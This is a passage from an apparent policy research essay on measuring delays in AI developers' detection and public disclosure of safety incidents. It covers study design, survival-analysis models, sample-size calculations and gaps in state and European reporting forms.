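Comparing a company with itself over time also avoids much of the problem. After OpenAI adopted its reporting framework, it published the two October cases faster than any of the five dated cases in its September batch. If these seven delays were independent and the framework had no effect, the chance of the two later cases being the quickest would be 1 in 21. But OpenAI published all five earlier cases on 16 September through a single decision, so their delays were not independent and the evidence is much weaker than a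 1 in 21 chance would be.

### A study that could separate the causes

A useful study would record five dates for each incident: when it happened, when the first alert came, when someone recognised what had happened, when the developer told the victim or an authority, and when the public learned of it. Recording the first alert separately would help distinguish a developer that detected nothing from one that ignored its own alert.

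The list of incidents should not depend on which ones developers chose to announce. It could draw on regulators' confidential files and victims' security logs. Independent evaluators could also stage harmless incidents inside a developer's systems, with its general consent but without telling the monitoring staff when. The evaluators would know the true number of incidents and the exact time of each, which no outbreak study has had. Staged incidents would measure only detection, though, because nobody has a reason to hide them from the public.

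For real incidents, the analysis could use the same Cox regression as the outbreak studies, but give each company its own baseline:

h(t) = h(company, t) × e^(βx)

Here x is a predictor, such as whether a legal deadline applied, and β is its effect. Only comparisons within a company contribute to β, so lasting differences between companies cannot distort it. The model also needs a term for calendar time, because otherwise the estimated effect of a new law would include any steady improvement that was already under way.

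New York and Illinois provide a natural test of whether deadlines speed up reporting. On 1 January 2027, the shortest state deadline for reporting a critical safety incident falls from 15 days to 72 hours. If the deadlines work, the time from detection to notification should fall for incidents that meet the definition but not for other incidents, which could serve as a control, as measles did in the meningitis study. The time to detection should not change. If detection sped up just as much, better monitoring would be a more likely cause than the deadline. Very few incidents may meet the definition, which would weaken the test.

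The number of incidents needed depends on how large an effect the study should be able to find. For a comparison of two groups, a standard approximation is:

d = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [q(1 − q)(ln HR)²]

Here d is the number of dated disclosures, q is the share of them in one group, and HR is the hazard ratio. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. If one group's daily chance of disclosure is double the other's and the groups are equal in size, d = 7.84 / (0.25 × 0.48) ≈ 65.

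| Hazard ratio | Disclosures needed, equal groups | Disclosures needed, seven in one group for each one in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 | 436 |
| 2 | 65 | 149 |
| 3 | 26 | 59 |

The split between groups in the last column is roughly the split between OpenAI and everyone else in the 2026 incidents. A doubled daily chance is already a large effect, and many effects in the outbreak studies were smaller.

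Even 65 is optimistic because the calculation treats the delays as independent. Cases from one company tend to resemble each other, which multiplies the number needed by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per company and ρ is their correlation. With eight cases per company and a correlation of 0.2, a comparison between groups of companies would need 65 × 2.4 = 156 disclosures, from about 20 companies. Fewer than 20 companies may build models of this kind. Comparisons within companies avoid much of this increase, which is another reason to prefer them.

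Public records from 2026 give both a detection date and a publication date for only about six incidents, all from OpenAI. At that rate, it would take more than ten years to reach 65. The number may well grow quickly as companies use more agents, but existing reporting rules alone will not supply the missing dates. The three state laws require a report to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. The European code calls for the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events, but not the date the developer became aware of it. A regulator who received only the required details could not calculate the detection delay or tell whether the developer had met the deadline.

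Researchers will not see the individual reports either. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs the portal through which developers and members of the public submit reports in confidence. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even lawmakers' copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

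The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) is an indicator that sets out what developers should report to governments and how soon. It could help classify developers by their reporting commitments, but their actual reporting delays would have to be measured separately.

Adding the date of discovery to the official forms would help this research more than a new law would. Regulators could then publish the median time from incident to discovery and from discovery to report without naming any company. New York's office has explicit authority to consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for the date without waiting for the legislature. With only one or two reports a year, even a median could identify the company involved, so the office would have to combine several years or pool its figures with those of other states.
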